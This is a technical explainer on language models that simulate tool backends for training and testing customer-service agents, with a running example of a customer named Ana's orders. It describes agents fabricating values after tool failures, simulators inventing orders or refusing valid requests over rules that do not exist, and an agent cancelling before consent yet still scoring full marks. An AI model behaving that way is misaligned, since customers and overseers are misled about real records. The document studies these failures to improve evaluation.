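# Inconsistent LLM-simulated tool responses in synthetic customer-service environments

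## What a synthetic customer-service environment is made of

A customer-service agent is a large language model that talks with customers and acts on the company's records, for example by looking up or cancelling an order, correcting an address or issuing a refund. Developers often train and test such agents in synthetic environments, where software simulates the customer and the company's systems. In some of these environments, a program and a database produce the result of each action, while in others a second language model writes what a database might have returned. That second model can invent an order or contradict what it wrote earlier, and the agent then trains on that output.

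*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a customer-service environment that much later work copies or reacts against. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, with two domains, a shop and an airline. At each step the agent writes either a message to the customer or a tool call. A tool is a function with a fixed name and list of arguments, such as get_order or cancel_order. Read calls only return information, while write calls change the records. The shop has seven write tools and eight others, and its database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The state is the full content of the database at a given moment. Neither the agent nor the customer sees the state directly, and the agent learns about it only from what the tools return.

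The customer is also a language model. Its prompt specifies an identity, a goal and some preferences, and it sees the conversation but not the tool calls. The agent's prompt contains the company's written rules, called the policy. In the shop, the agent must verify the customer's identity, get an explicit yes before making any change, and cancel only orders that are still pending. Code enforces part of the policy. For instance, the exchange tool returns an error unless the order's status is "delivered". Other rules appear only in the prompt. The airline's cancellation tool, for example, does not check whether the fare conditions permit a cancellation, so the agent must check before calling it.

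A scenario specifies the customer's goal, what the customer knows, the initial records and the result a correct agent would reach. A rollout is one attempt at a scenario, and a trajectory is the complete record of the rollout's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. At the end, a check scores the trajectory or determines whether it is kept as training data.

### States, calls and outputs

Let s stand for the state, a for a tool call and o for the output that the agent receives. An executable backend, meaning program code with a stored database, computes two things from each call:

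s' = T(s, a)  and  o = O(s, a).

T gives the next state and O gives the output. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models imitate tool backends, uses this notation and adds a term for inputs such as the clock time at which the code runs. Both functions are deterministic once those inputs are fixed. A read leaves the state unchanged, so T(s, a) = s. A successful write normally makes s' differ from s, while a failed write leaves the state unchanged and returns an error as o.

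A read that comes after a write must agree with it, because O works from the stored values that T has just changed. The same call in the same state also returns the same output, however often the developer repeats the rollout.

Suppose a customer, Ana, has two orders at a small online shop. Order W100 is a $60 lamp and is still pending. Order W200 is a $45 kettle and has been delivered. She paid for both with a gift card, which is now empty. The shop's policy has two rules: the agent may cancel only pending orders, and refunds go only to the original payment method. The agent has two tools, get_order(order_id) and cancel_order(order_id, refund_to). The code of cancel_order returns an error if the order is not pending, but it does not check where the refund goes, so the second rule exists only in the policy.

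Ana writes that she wants to cancel both orders, have the money on her credit card, and know how much she will get back. The agent calls get_order for each order. The call for W100 returns a lamp, $60, pending, gift card, and the call for W200 returns a kettle, $45, delivered, gift card. Both calls are reads, so neither changes the state. The agent explains that it cannot cancel the kettle because the shop has already delivered it, and that the $60 for the lamp would have to go back to the gift card. It asks whether to go ahead, and Ana agrees. The agent then calls cancel_order with W100 and the gift card as arguments. This write changes the status of W100 and the balance of the gift card, and its output shows a cancelled order and a refund of $60. The agent tells Ana this, and the conversation ends.

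| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| W100 (lamp, $60) | pending | cancelled |
| W200 (kettle, $45) | delivered | delivered |
| Gift card balance | $0 | $60 |
| Refunds to credit card | none | none |

If Ana came back a minute later and asked about the lamp, get_order would return "cancelled" even if nobody remembered the earlier conversation.

### How τ-bench scores a conversation

For every task in τ-bench, annotators record in advance the write calls that a correct agent would make. For Ana the list has one entry, the cancellation of W100 with a refund to the gift card. After the conversation the benchmark compares the database with the goal state that those writes produce. The reward is a product of two terms, each 0 or 1:

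r = r_action × r_output.

The first term is 1 only if the final database is identical to the goal. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, here the string "60". The agent can read the orders in any sequence and phrase its messages as it likes, since neither affects the comparison.

This final-state check catches errors that don't show up in the tool outputs. If the agent gives in to Ana and sends the refund to her credit card, the call runs without an error, but the comparison fails because the gift card still holds $0. The check misses errors that don't affect the final database. An agent that cancels the lamp before Ana has said yes breaks a rule in the real τ-bench shop policy but still ends with the right database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

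The comparison also works only if each scenario has a single acceptable outcome. If Ana's instructions didn't specify whether she still wants to cancel once she hears about the gift card, two agents could both act correctly and finish with different databases. To remove such ambiguities, annotators drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory and revised the instruction, then repeated the process. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely or never solved.

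An agent's score reflects its attention to the policy much more in some domains than in others. In the preprint of the same paper, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) deleted the policy from the agent's prompt and reran the tasks. The success rate of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, which have intricate rules, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks. Common sense is evidently enough for most of the shop tasks that GPT-4o could solve at all, so a good score there is weak evidence that an agent has used the policy.

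A fixed backend also helps measure reliability. τ-bench reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of a task. If c of n trials succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The benchmark then averages these estimates over tasks. GPT-4o solved about 61% of shop tasks in a single trial but fewer than 25% in all eight trials. Because the database responds identically every time, the variation can come only from the wording of the customer and the agent.

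Those scores date from 2024. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, now reports that leading models routinely score above 80% on its airline, retail and telecom tasks. The telecom tasks come from a successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), in which the simulated customer also has tools. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the successor still scores airline and retail tasks by checking both the database and what the agent told the customer.

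### Two ways of training on trajectories

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects trajectories, keeps those that pass the check and trains a model to reproduce the agent's part in them. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, a paper from the payment company PayPal, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) had a strong model attempt 157 training scenarios ten times each. They kept the 1,209 of the 1,570 trajectories that a language model judged successful and cut them into 8,057 pairs. Each pair consists of the history up to some point and the agent's next message or tool call, and training makes that next step more probable given the history. Because the tool outputs are part of the history, the model learns to act on them as given, not to write them. If a tool output is false, the model learns how to act in a situation that no real shop would produce.

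Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, called rollouts. The check turns each rollout's result into a reward, and training makes the steps of well-rewarded rollouts more likely. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, gave a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure. Their algorithm, GRPO, runs the same task several times and scores each rollout as (R − μ) / σ, where R is the rollout's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts at Ana's task succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The method treats differences within the group as results of the agent's actions. It also requires an environment that can respond during a rollout to any call the model makes, including calls that no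 stored trajectory contains.

### Why developers do without a backend

The first obstacle is engineering, because each tool needs real code even in a deliberately simple shop. Before it changes any field, the τ-bench function for exchanging items must find the order, confirm that the shop has delivered it, match every old item, confirm that every replacement is available and of the same product, add up the price difference and check it against the gift-card balance. Larger worlds need much more code. Chuang and colleagues cite figures for AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and people for testing coding agents, which took about 60,000 lines of code for the engine, 40,000 more for the benchmark, some 1,800 unit tests and 14 months of work. Li and colleagues add that this effort does not carry over, since every new environment needs its own tools and setup. A company may also want to train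 an agent on tools that its engineers have not finished, when it has only a description of what each tool should do and no code to run.

Developers could use real conversations instead of synthetic ones, but production logs contain personal details and payment credentials that would have to be removed first, as Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), also from PayPal, point out in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*. Paying people to write conversations is slow. Khedar and colleagues estimate that an annotator produces 10 to 40 examples an hour and that most of them fail review. They cite no measurement for this, but at that rate 10,000 examples would take between 250 and 1,000 hours even if none were rejected.

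That leaves live services, which are unreliable to train against. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the public web services behind an older benchmark, ToolBench, and found that only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the service was no longer available, and some because the caller lacked authorisation. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rules out live services for its own training because of cost, instability and privacy, and *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) also describes them as expensive and unstable. A retailer's own order system is presumably more stable than a mix of public services, but no retailer would let a half-trained agent practise on it, since a mistaken write could cancel or refund a customer's order. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) notes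 that easily accessible services are often simple and read-only, so they are not much help for customer service, which depends on writes.

Most of these complaints come from groups proposing an environment that is easier to build, and AppWorld is much larger than a shop with fifteen tools. Language models can also write backend code, which weakens the argument based on engineering effort. Still, *CM2* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for tool use, calls simulation the dominant approach.

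### When nothing computes the next state

A tool simulator is a language model that generates a tool's output instead of running the tool's code. In the simplest design, it receives a description of the tools, the conversation so far and the new call, and it produces a plausible output. No separate function updates the environment's state. Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent requests an airline customer's profile. The simulator has no such profile. Its reasoning text mentions the missing information and includes a plan to fill the remaining fields with plausible data. The output then contains an e-mail address, a street address in New York and a date of birth, none of which is stored in a database. A later call will return the same date of birth only if the model copies it from the transcript.

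Liu and colleagues describe how the model, which does not receive s, must reconstruct the current state from the history of calls and outputs, work out the effect of the new call and write the output, all in one prediction. The output then joins the history, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. In Ana's shop, the lamp's new status would be recorded only in an earlier output, and there would be no record of the $60 on her gift card unless some output had mentioned it. If the simulator's prompt did not list her orders, get_order might return the kettle as pending, and cancel_order would then most likely succeed even though the policy forbids cancelling that order.

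A simulated tool may also return different outputs for identical calls in identical states. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) raises this problem for reinforcement learning, where a model attempts the same task many times. If the kettle is delivered in five of Ana's eight rollouts and pending in three, comparing the rollouts partly measures the simulator's inconsistency rather than the model's performance. The final-state check also fails, because the conversation leaves a transcript but no database to compare with the goal state.

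## How a language model stands in for a tool

A tool simulator can only work from what the developer gives it. A model that receives only a list of tools has to make up every order, while a model that receives the current records and the tool's source code has all the information a real backend would use. Most published simulators fall between these extremes. The table sorts them into five kinds by what the model receives.

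| Kind of simulator | What the model receives | Where the state resides | What could keep outputs consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation | Tool descriptions and an example; it writes the entire conversation in one generation | Only in the text that the model is writing | The model's use of its own earlier text |
| History-based | The conversation so far and the new call; it writes one output | In the transcript | Copying from earlier outputs |
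| Scenario-based | The same, plus the initial records | Initial records in the prompt, later changes in the transcript | A fixed starting point for every output |
| State-based | The current state and the new call | In a stored document that changes after each write | Every output starts from the same document |
| Code-based | The current state, the new call and the tool's source code | In the same kind of document | The document, plus the exact rules of the tool |

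In a whole-conversation simulator, the same model writes the customer, the agent and the tool outputs, so it does not answer calls from a separate agent. If a tool output contains an order W100, the order exists because the model has just written it.

A history-based simulator writes one output at a time for an agent that runs separately. Liu and colleagues describe its task in terms of probability. Let h be the history of calls and outputs so far. Many different databases could have produced h, and the most that the simulator can infer is a belief state,

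b(s) = Pr(S = s | h),

which assigns a probability to each possible database s. Before the agent looks up Ana's kettle, the order could be pending, delivered or cancelled. Once an output has shown it as delivered, only databases with a delivered kettle remain possible until a write changes the order. A simulator that picked a status at the first lookup and kept to it would look to the agent exactly like a database that had held the record all along. A language model, however, can keep to its choice only by copying it from the transcript. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* makes this easier by adding a map of earlier calls and responses to the simulator's prompt.

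A scenario-based simulator starts with more information. For Ana, the prompt would list the lamp as pending, the kettle as delivered and the gift card as empty, so the first lookup of either order requires only copying. That list stays the same after a write, however. If s₀ is the initial state and the agent has made calls a₁ to aₜ, the current state is

sₜ = T(… T(T(s₀, a₁), a₂) …, aₜ),

and the model has to work this out again for every output. After the cancellation, the prompt contains two statuses for the lamp, "pending" in the initial records and "cancelled" in the transcript, and the model must use the later one.

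State-based simulators avoid this replay because they keep the latest version of every record in a document outside the conversation. A language model still predicts how each call changes that document, and its mistakes persist. If it marks the lamp as cancelled but fails to credit the gift card, every later read of the balance will return $0. Those reads match the stored state, but a real shop would show $60.

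With the source code, the model no longer has to guess a tool's rules from its name and description. Liu and colleagues use this design in their benchmark. The model receives the state s, the call a and the code of the tool. It then predicts an output ô and a list of changes Δ̂, each of which adds, modifies or deletes one item. An ordinary program applies the list:

ŝ' = Apply(s, Δ̂).

When the agent cancels the lamp order, Δ̂ should contain two changes, one to the order's status and one to the gift card's balance. The model can also see from the code what the tool does not check, so an accurate simulator of cancel_order would let the agent send Ana's refund to her credit card.

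A developer who has working code and a stored state can usually run the code, as Liu and colleagues do to get the correct answers. Their benchmark supplies the true state before every call, which separates errors in predicting a single step from errors in reconstructing earlier steps. They caution that results from this setting need separate validation before anyone applies them to environments with implicit rules or no runnable reference.

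### From single web requests to simulated companies

Early simulators gave the model even less than a conversation history. In *ToolAlpaca*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) wanted to teach small language models to use tools they had never seen, which required examples from hundreds of tools. They took the names and short introductions of 500 web services from a public list and had ChatGPT write full documentation for each one. Language models then played a user, an assistant and a "tool executor", which produced the tool outputs, so the services did not have to work. After filtering, the collection held 3,938 examples covering 426 tools.

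The executor's prompt contains the tool's name, its formal specification and the current request, but no earlier messages or outputs. Tang and colleagues instruct the model to return realistic data instead of placeholders, and at least three results whenever a request sets no limit. Such a tool would therefore list at least three orders for Ana, although she has two. They also require that if a function needs an identifier users wouldn't know, another function supplies it. An assistant might search for a product, receive its identifier and request the product's details in a second call. The executor would write those details without the search result in its prompt.

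This mattered little for their purpose. The examples averaged 1.66 steps, and about 64% had a single function call. In a sample of 100 examples, a human annotator judged 92% of the tool responses effective. Because each example had so few calls, the 92% figure is only weak evidence about consistency between calls.

Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, also in 2023, for safety testing. It uses a language model to imitate tools, so testers can watch an agent make a dangerous mistake without causing real damage.

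Guo and colleagues used simulation to keep a benchmark usable after many of its web services stopped working. Their server handles each call in up to three steps. It first checks a cache for a response to the same function with the same arguments. If it finds none, it tries the real service. If that also fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response, using the documentation and up to five real calls from the cache as examples. The server saves the new response, so later identical calls return the same text.

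Caching gives a benchmark the stability it needs when the tool is a dictionary or a list of public holidays. In a shop it would cause errors, because the cache looks up responses only by function and arguments, not by the current state. The first get_order call for W100 returns "pending". After the cancellation, the same call would still return "pending".

A successor, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), replaces the general-purpose model with one trained to imitate more than 7,000 real web services. It trains one version further on a dataset of 110,700 examples from the older benchmark's accumulated calls, with 200 set aside for testing. Such training can teach a model what a service's responses look like, but the prompt still has to supply whether W100 is pending at a particular moment in Ana's conversation.

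By 2025, developers were also using simulated tools to train large models. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a pipeline that generates tens of thousands of training examples. Moonshot collected the specifications of more than 3,000 real tools and had language models create over 20,000 more. Like other developers, it chose simulation because real environments are expensive, complex and limited by privacy constraints.

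This simulator is state-based, since it maintains a state and updates it after each call. The description of the pipeline omits what form the state takes and how the updates work, so it is hard to judge how reliably the simulator preserves a customer's records. The developers also deliberately add randomness to produce partial failures and unusual cases as well as successes. Real services fail too, and an agent should learn to cope with that, but an intended failure can look the same in a trajectory as a simulator's mistake.

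A language model then judges each trajectory against a rubric, a list of success criteria for the task, and the developers keep only the trajectories that pass. They acknowledge that simulation has limited fidelity, so where authenticity is crucial, particularly in programming, they add environments that run real code and check the results with tests.

### Simia-SFT: one model writes the whole conversation

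Li and colleagues at the University of Washington, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University built two systems that work without a backend. Simia-SFT writes conversations for supervised fine-tuning, and Simia-RL simulates an environment for reinforcement learning.

Simia-SFT expands a small set of existing conversations, called seeds, into a much larger one. The customer-service seeds come from APIGen-MT, a dataset with about 3,500 conversations similar to the τ-bench shop tasks and 1,500 similar to the airline tasks. Li and colleagues turned these 5,000 seeds into 90,000 conversations in four stages:

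1. **Filtering the seeds.** A language model checks whether each seed completes its task and has all its parts, whether its reasoning and actions fit together, and whether its format is correct. Li and colleagues discard seeds that fail any of these checks.
2. **Building the prompt.** They combine the tool specifications, the policy, the required format and one seed as an example.
3. **Generating a conversation.** GPT-5 or o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI, writes a complete new conversation in a single call. They set the temperature, which controls how random the text is, to 1.0 and repeat the process to obtain varied results.
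4. **Repairing the text.** A program fixes common errors in JSON, the structured text format of the tool calls, such as missing brackets. It then confirms that each call names an available tool, puts the calls into a uniform format and removes conversations that it can't parse.

The prompt for the customer-service conversations calls for a new scenario that requires similar problem-solving to the seed. It sets strict format rules, limits the model to the listed tools and calls for about as many turns as in the example. None of its rules cover consistency between tool outputs. It also doesn't supply initial records for the new scenario, so the model has to invent the customer's orders as it writes.

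The final stage doesn't catch contradictions either. Suppose a generated conversation shows Ana's kettle as delivered and, two turns later, shows the same order being successfully cancelled. The conversation passes because the JSON is valid and cancel_order is an available tool. The logic check in the first stage would not help, because it covers only the seeds, not the conversations generated from them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data remains "bounded by the synthesizer's semantic correctness".

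Generating the whole conversation in one pass also removes τ-bench's separation between the customer, the agent and the database. A model that writes all three parts can produce whatever order status lets the conversation end well. It can also have the agent look up an order number that the customer never gave.

Because the same model writes both the agent's actions and the tool's responses, a mistake in one is also likely to appear in the other. If the model wrongly treats delivered orders as cancellable, it may write both the agent's attempt to cancel one and a tool response confirming the cancellation. A separate backend would return an error, and the conversation would then show how the agent recovered.

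Having one model write everything could also help, because it never has to respond to an unexpected call from another agent and can steer the conversation away from records that would be hard to keep consistent. Li and colleagues leave open whether this reduces contradictions, since they evaluate the pipeline by how well the trained agents perform, not by the accuracy of the tool outputs.

### Simia-RL: one model as customer, shop and judge

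In Simia-RL, the agent in training writes its own messages and tool calls, and o4-mini supplies everything else. For the customer-service tasks, o4-mini receives the task description and policy, a reference conversation, the history so far and the agent's latest message. It then writes the customer's reply, writes a tool's output, or ends the conversation.

Li and colleagues instruct o4-mini to check the format of each tool call the agent makes and to return an error if the call is malformed. If the format is correct, o4-mini looks for related results in the reference conversation. It includes any it finds in the output and otherwise generates "reasonable results" from the call's arguments.

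Suppose the reference for Ana's task contains a lookup of the lamp but not the kettle. The simulator can copy the lamp's details, so they should stay much the same from one rollout to the next. If the agent asks about the kettle, the simulator has to invent a status, price and payment method. It may also get the lamp's status wrong after a cancellation, because the related result in the reference may still show the order as pending. The instructions don't specify that a more recent write takes precedence, so the simulator has to infer this from the history.

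The policy in the prompt creates another difference from a real backend. If the agent tried to refund the lamp to Ana's credit card, the simulator might return an error, perhaps explaining that the money must go to the gift card. The agent could then correct itself, although the real tool would give no such warning. Li and colleagues show a milder case from OfficeBench, a benchmark of office-software tasks. The real environment returned a fixed failure message, whereas the simulated one returned a message explaining that the action conflicted with a lunch break. They treat the more detailed feedback as a benefit because it helped the model adjust and complete the task.

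The simulator for those office tasks uses a different prompt, which includes the task's test data as well as the history of actions. This makes it scenario-based, even though Li and colleagues say their method needs no access to such data. The customer-service simulator is closer to the history-based kind, and the reference conversation supplies some of the records.

At the end of a rollout, o4-mini also decides the reward. For customer service, it receives the policy and the full conversation and judges whether the agent understood the task, followed the rules, formatted its tool calls correctly and handled the tool responses properly. Completing the customer's request is not enough if the agent broke the policy. o4-mini then outputs a written explanation and a reward of 0 or 1.

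Unlike the final-state check, this judgement can catch a cancellation made before Ana agrees. But the judge's prompt doesn't include the reference conversation or a list of the true records. If o4-mini, simulating the shop, describes Ana's delivered kettle as pending, the conversation shows an agent cancelling a pending order with the customer's consent, and the judge has no evidence of an error.

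## Hallucinated records

When a simulated get_order returns an order Ana never placed, the result looks just like output from a real database. Calling it an error requires a standard for what was true in the shop at that moment. An executable backend's stored state provides that standard, but a simulated shop needs a rule instead.

A hallucinated record is a record in a tool output that was not in the initial state and that no valid write by the agent has created so far. A write is valid if the tool's own rules would accept it in the state at the time of the call.

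When the agent cancels Ana's lamp order, the $60 refund is supported because a valid write created it. If the simulator wrongly accepts a cancellation of the delivered kettle, the resulting $45 refund is a hallucinated record, even if every later output agrees with it. A write is valid if it follows the tool's rules, even if it breaks company policy, so a lamp refund to Ana's credit card would be a genuine record. The definition excludes outdated facts, such as a "pending" status that get_order still returns for the lamp after the cancellation.

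### Inventions by the agent or the customer

An agent can also invent what a tool returned. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests for this with 1,024 items from 16 fictional domains, including banking, orders and inventory. Each item asks for an exact value that the agent can get only from a tool, but the tool call returns one of eight kinds of failed output. For example, a request for an account balance might return garbage characters or a message that the query found no rows, so any balance the agent then gives the customer is its own invention.

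*ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting errors in agents' answers, labels each answer by comparing it with the tool output. An answer is wrong if it contradicts a value, adds unsupported content, leaves out something the question required, or claims an action that no available tool can perform. An answer that is complete and faithful to the output is labeled "Correct". If a simulator invents a toaster order and the agent tells Ana that her toaster is on its way, that answer is correct by this standard. A detector of this kind can't find hallucinated records because it treats the tool output as true.

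The simulated customer can make things up too. Chuang and colleagues count a user hallucination when the customer's messages are inconsistent with the scenario's user facts, the customer's goal or the agent's replies. This happened in 0.67% of conversations with their default customer, who gives complete information from the start. The rate was 1.87% for a confused customer and 2.75% for one who first leaves out key details. An invented detail can lead to a hallucinated record. If the simulated Ana mentions an order that isn't in her scenario, the agent will look it up, and the tool simulator must return an error or invent a record of it.

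### Details that nobody specified

No scenario specifies every detail. If Ana asks what colour her lamp is and the initial records don't say, the answer "white" is strictly unsupported, but it only fills a gap in a genuine record. The lamp exists, a real shop would have its colour on file, and white is compatible with everything the scenario specifies. The added detail is harmless as long as later outputs repeat it and nothing in the task depends on it. An invented payment method, order status or price would be harmful, because the shop's refund rule depends on all three.

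In an example conversation from Chuang and colleagues, a customer is comparing running shoes, and the simulated search returns three shoes with ratings, shipping prices to the cent and the number of pairs left in size 10 (five, seven and four). If the scenario didn't contain these numbers, the simulator made them up. The stock counts don't matter to a customer who only wants to compare prices, but they would determine whether a customer could buy six pairs of one shoe.

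*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye et al., 2025), a system that generates and simulates tools for training, requires such completion. Its simulator receives metadata that encodes the current state of the task. If a valid call is unrelated to the metadata, the simulator must generate a new, reasonable response, and the evaluation counts this as a success. If the call contradicts the metadata, for example by referring to a user who doesn't exist, the simulator must return an error. The researchers checked 200 responses by hand and judged 94% correct. Because that sample includes made-up responses to valid calls, the figure doesn't measure how often the simulator invents records.

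The approach depends on distinguishing records that a scenario does not mention from records that do not exist. Database designers usually make a closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the database as false. A scenario, however, may include only the details its writer thought relevant. If it lists two orders for Ana, she might still have a third, W300. The writer can rule this out by stating that she has no other orders.

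### Three hard cases

Suppose Ana asks about order W300, and the shop has no such order. The get_order tool should return an error. If the simulator returns a pending order for a $30 toaster, it has hallucinated a record, and the agent may then cancel the order and tell Ana to expect a refund of $30 that she never paid. The lookup also can no longer be used to train or test the agent to tell Ana that it can't find the order and ask her to check the number.

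This verdict requires an initial state that covers Ana's orders. In Simia-SFT, one model writes the whole conversation without initial records, so no order has a record to support it. If the first mention of an order were instead treated as revealing part of an unwritten initial state, any lookup could succeed, and the definition could no longer distinguish invented orders from the shop's actual orders.

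A call can also contain a false claim. The tools of Chuang and colleagues take requests in plain language, so their agent might write "Cancel Ana's pending order W200" after the shop has already delivered the kettle. If the output describes W200 as a pending order that is now cancelled, the simulator has copied "pending" from the agent's request. That status lacks support, because the agent's claim is not a write. A call can supply values for a valid write to store, such as Ana's new address, but it is not evidence of what the database already contains.

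The simulator of Li and colleagues filled an airline customer's profile with plausible data, and each field should be judged separately. The profile contains an e-mail address, a birth date, a membership level and one reservation number, T702LM. If the customer exists, the e-mail address only fills in a missing detail and is probably harmless. The birth date matters if the airline uses it to verify identity, because a customer who gives a different date would fail the check. The membership level matters if it determines how many bags she can bring for free.

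The reservation number T702LM is supported if it came from the reservation details mentioned in the simulator's reasoning text. If the simulator made it up, it is a hallucinated record in the full sense, and a later lookup would require the simulator to invent flights, passengers and prices too. By listing only one reservation, the output also implies that the customer has no others, which only a real state could confirm.

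### Why simulators invent records

Incomplete scenarios are the most direct cause of hallucinated records. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but the scenario doesn't say when Ana's kettle was delivered. The agent has to look up the date, and the simulator has to invent one, because a real order record would include a delivery date and returning an error would be wrong. The invented date then determines whether Ana can return the kettle.

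In other scenarios the customer's goal refers to a missing record. Khedar and colleagues describe a customer who wants to dispute a charge when the backend contains no matching transaction. If the simulator correctly reports that the charge doesn't exist, the customer cannot reach the goal. If it invents the charge, the conversation runs smoothly, but training on the resulting data teaches a model to hallucinate. Castellani and colleagues reduce this risk by building each task one call at a time. An agent attempts each step in the simulator, and the pipeline regenerates the step if any argument doesn't come from the task description or an earlier interaction.

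The simulator's instructions can also lead it to return a record rather than an error. The prompt in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* first tells the simulator to check that the call is readable and the tool exists. Its sample errors cover a malformed call, an unknown tool and a missing parameter. It then tells the simulator to return "concrete, specific data". A lookup of W300 passes these checks because it is well formed, names an existing tool and includes its one argument. A detailed toaster order then fits the instruction better than "not found".

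Liu and colleagues found that language models usually simulate errors correctly when they receive the current state and the tool's code. Their benchmark contains 20 calls that the real code rejects. All seven models they tested left the state unchanged every time, and six reproduced the exact error in 80% to 95% of cases. The seventh scored 15%, mainly because it returned the message without its outer format. Twenty calls is a small sample, and a history-based simulator has neither the state nor the code. Still, the result suggests that much of the problem comes from missing information and one-sided prompts rather than a general tendency to avoid returning "not found".

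In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a call requests an analysis of a single stock, Toyota. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the full state and the code, updated Toyota correctly. But it also reported that it had analysed two stocks and added a complete analysis of Sony, with moving averages, an upward trend and a confidence score. Neither the call nor the state gave any reason to include Sony. The real code produced only the Toyota analysis, so identifying the Sony record as hallucinated doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

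Simulators also make the opposite error and reject valid requests. The same model refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress. In another case, four models rejected three valid wildlife observations. Three of the models objected to ordinary latitudes such as 38.75, and the fourth flagged observations more than eleven days apart as duplicates recorded within one minute of each other. In Ana's shop, such a simulator might refuse to cancel the lamp because of a deadline that isn't in the code. These errors add no record, but they also put a false fact or rule into the output.

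One remedy is to return an error by default. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) uses recorded calls to real services. If the agent repeats a recorded call, the simulator replays the output. Otherwise, a language model writes a response based on the most similar recordings, and if none of them applies, the simulator returns an error. This keeps fabricated records out of training but causes false errors, since a record may exist even though nobody looked it up during the recording. For example, if the recordings covered only Ana's lamp, a lookup of her kettle would return an error, and the agent would wrongly learn that the kettle does not exist.

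Requiring outputs to agree with one another gives weaker protection. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) use simulated conversations to screen customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank before a live trial. Simulated tool outputs must match the tool's format and remain consistent, so a record that the agent looks up twice must not change unless some action occurs between the lookups. An invented bank card with the same details each time would meet both requirements. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not test backend behaviour or persistent state, and they use it to choose candidates for live tests, not to replace those tests.

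### How often PayPal's simulated tools invent information

Chuang and colleagues measured hallucination in an environment without a database. They ran each of 51 test scenarios ten times, and a language-model judge compared each full conversation with its scenario. In their default setup, the judge found a tool hallucination in 1.33% of conversations, with a standard error of 0.53 percentage points. A conversation with several invented records counts only once.

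In this environment, a language model called the state tracker infers the database content from the conversation. The tool simulator, another language model, reads this structured guess, called the proxy state. When Chuang and colleagues replaced the default tracker with the weaker GPT-4o, the hallucination rate rose to 3.61%, with a standard error of 0.88 points. If the estimates for the two trackers are independent, the difference between them is a little over twice its standard error. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

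Chuang and colleagues then removed a random share of the initial records from the scenarios while keeping the agent fixed. The more records they removed, the more often the tools hallucinated. Removing facts about the customer likewise raised the rate of user hallucinations. When a record is missing, the simulator can report that it has no such information, but this experiment shows that it often invents the information instead. The 1.33% rate therefore depends on careful scenarios as well as on the model, as the researchers note. It is not a reasonable estimate for a pipeline that supplies no initial records.

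The figure also depends on what the judge counts as a hallucination. Chuang and colleagues define a tool hallucination as information that neither the initial records nor the agent's query supports. The definition has to allow information from the query because a tool that changes an address must repeat the new address. But it allows this for every tool call, not only for those that change records. If the agent asks for a refund on "the $80 lamp", the query supports an output that confirms a price of $80, although Ana paid $60. Likewise, if the agent's query describes the delivered kettle as pending, the tool can return the same status. Taken literally, the definition does not count an output as a hallucination when it confirms the agent's mistake, even though a real database would have corrected it.

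A customer's false claims can get through the same way. Suppose the simulated Ana invents a $30 toaster, the agent includes it in a query, and the simulator returns a matching order. The judge should record a user hallucination but not a tool hallucination, because the query supports the tool output. A strict definition would count both as hallucinations.

Chuang and colleagues checked the judge against two experts' labels for 50 conversations and report 94.7% agreement on tool hallucinations. But at a rate of 1.33%, 50 conversations should contain fewer than one hallucination, so a judge that never reported any would also agree with the experts in nearly all cases. The 5.3% disagreement is also four times the rate the judge is supposed to measure. Validation would require a sample with many known hallucinations, for example from the runs with missing records. Without it, the rise in hallucinations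 after removing records is better evidence than the exact level of 1.33%.

### StateGen and its state manager

Khedar and colleagues, who include some of the same PayPal researchers, designed a data-generation system called StateGen to prevent hallucinated records. Each run starts from three inputs. The first is a scenario, and the second describes the simulated customer through 23 traits, such as patience and frustration. The third contains the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and a template for each tool that specifies how the simulator should behave.

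Language models fill four roles. A user simulator writes the customer's messages, the agent under test replies and calls tools, a tool simulator writes the outputs, and a judge scores the finished conversation. A fifth model, the state manager, keeps the state as a structured document and takes no part in the conversation. Companies can also simulate several cooperating agents, for example one for payments and one for disputes. The main agent calls them as tools, and they all share the same state document.

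Each tool call triggers two steps. With aₜ for the call, oₜ for the output, sₜ for the state and Dₜ for the template of the called tool, they are:

oₜ ~ M_tool(Dₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

sₜ = M_state(sₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ)

First, the tool simulator M_tool generates an output from the template, the current state and the call. The symbol ~ means the model samples this output, so the same inputs can produce different text. Then the state manager M_state generates the new state from the old state, the call and the output. It runs at temperature 0, the least random setting, which makes its updates more repeatable but not more accurate.

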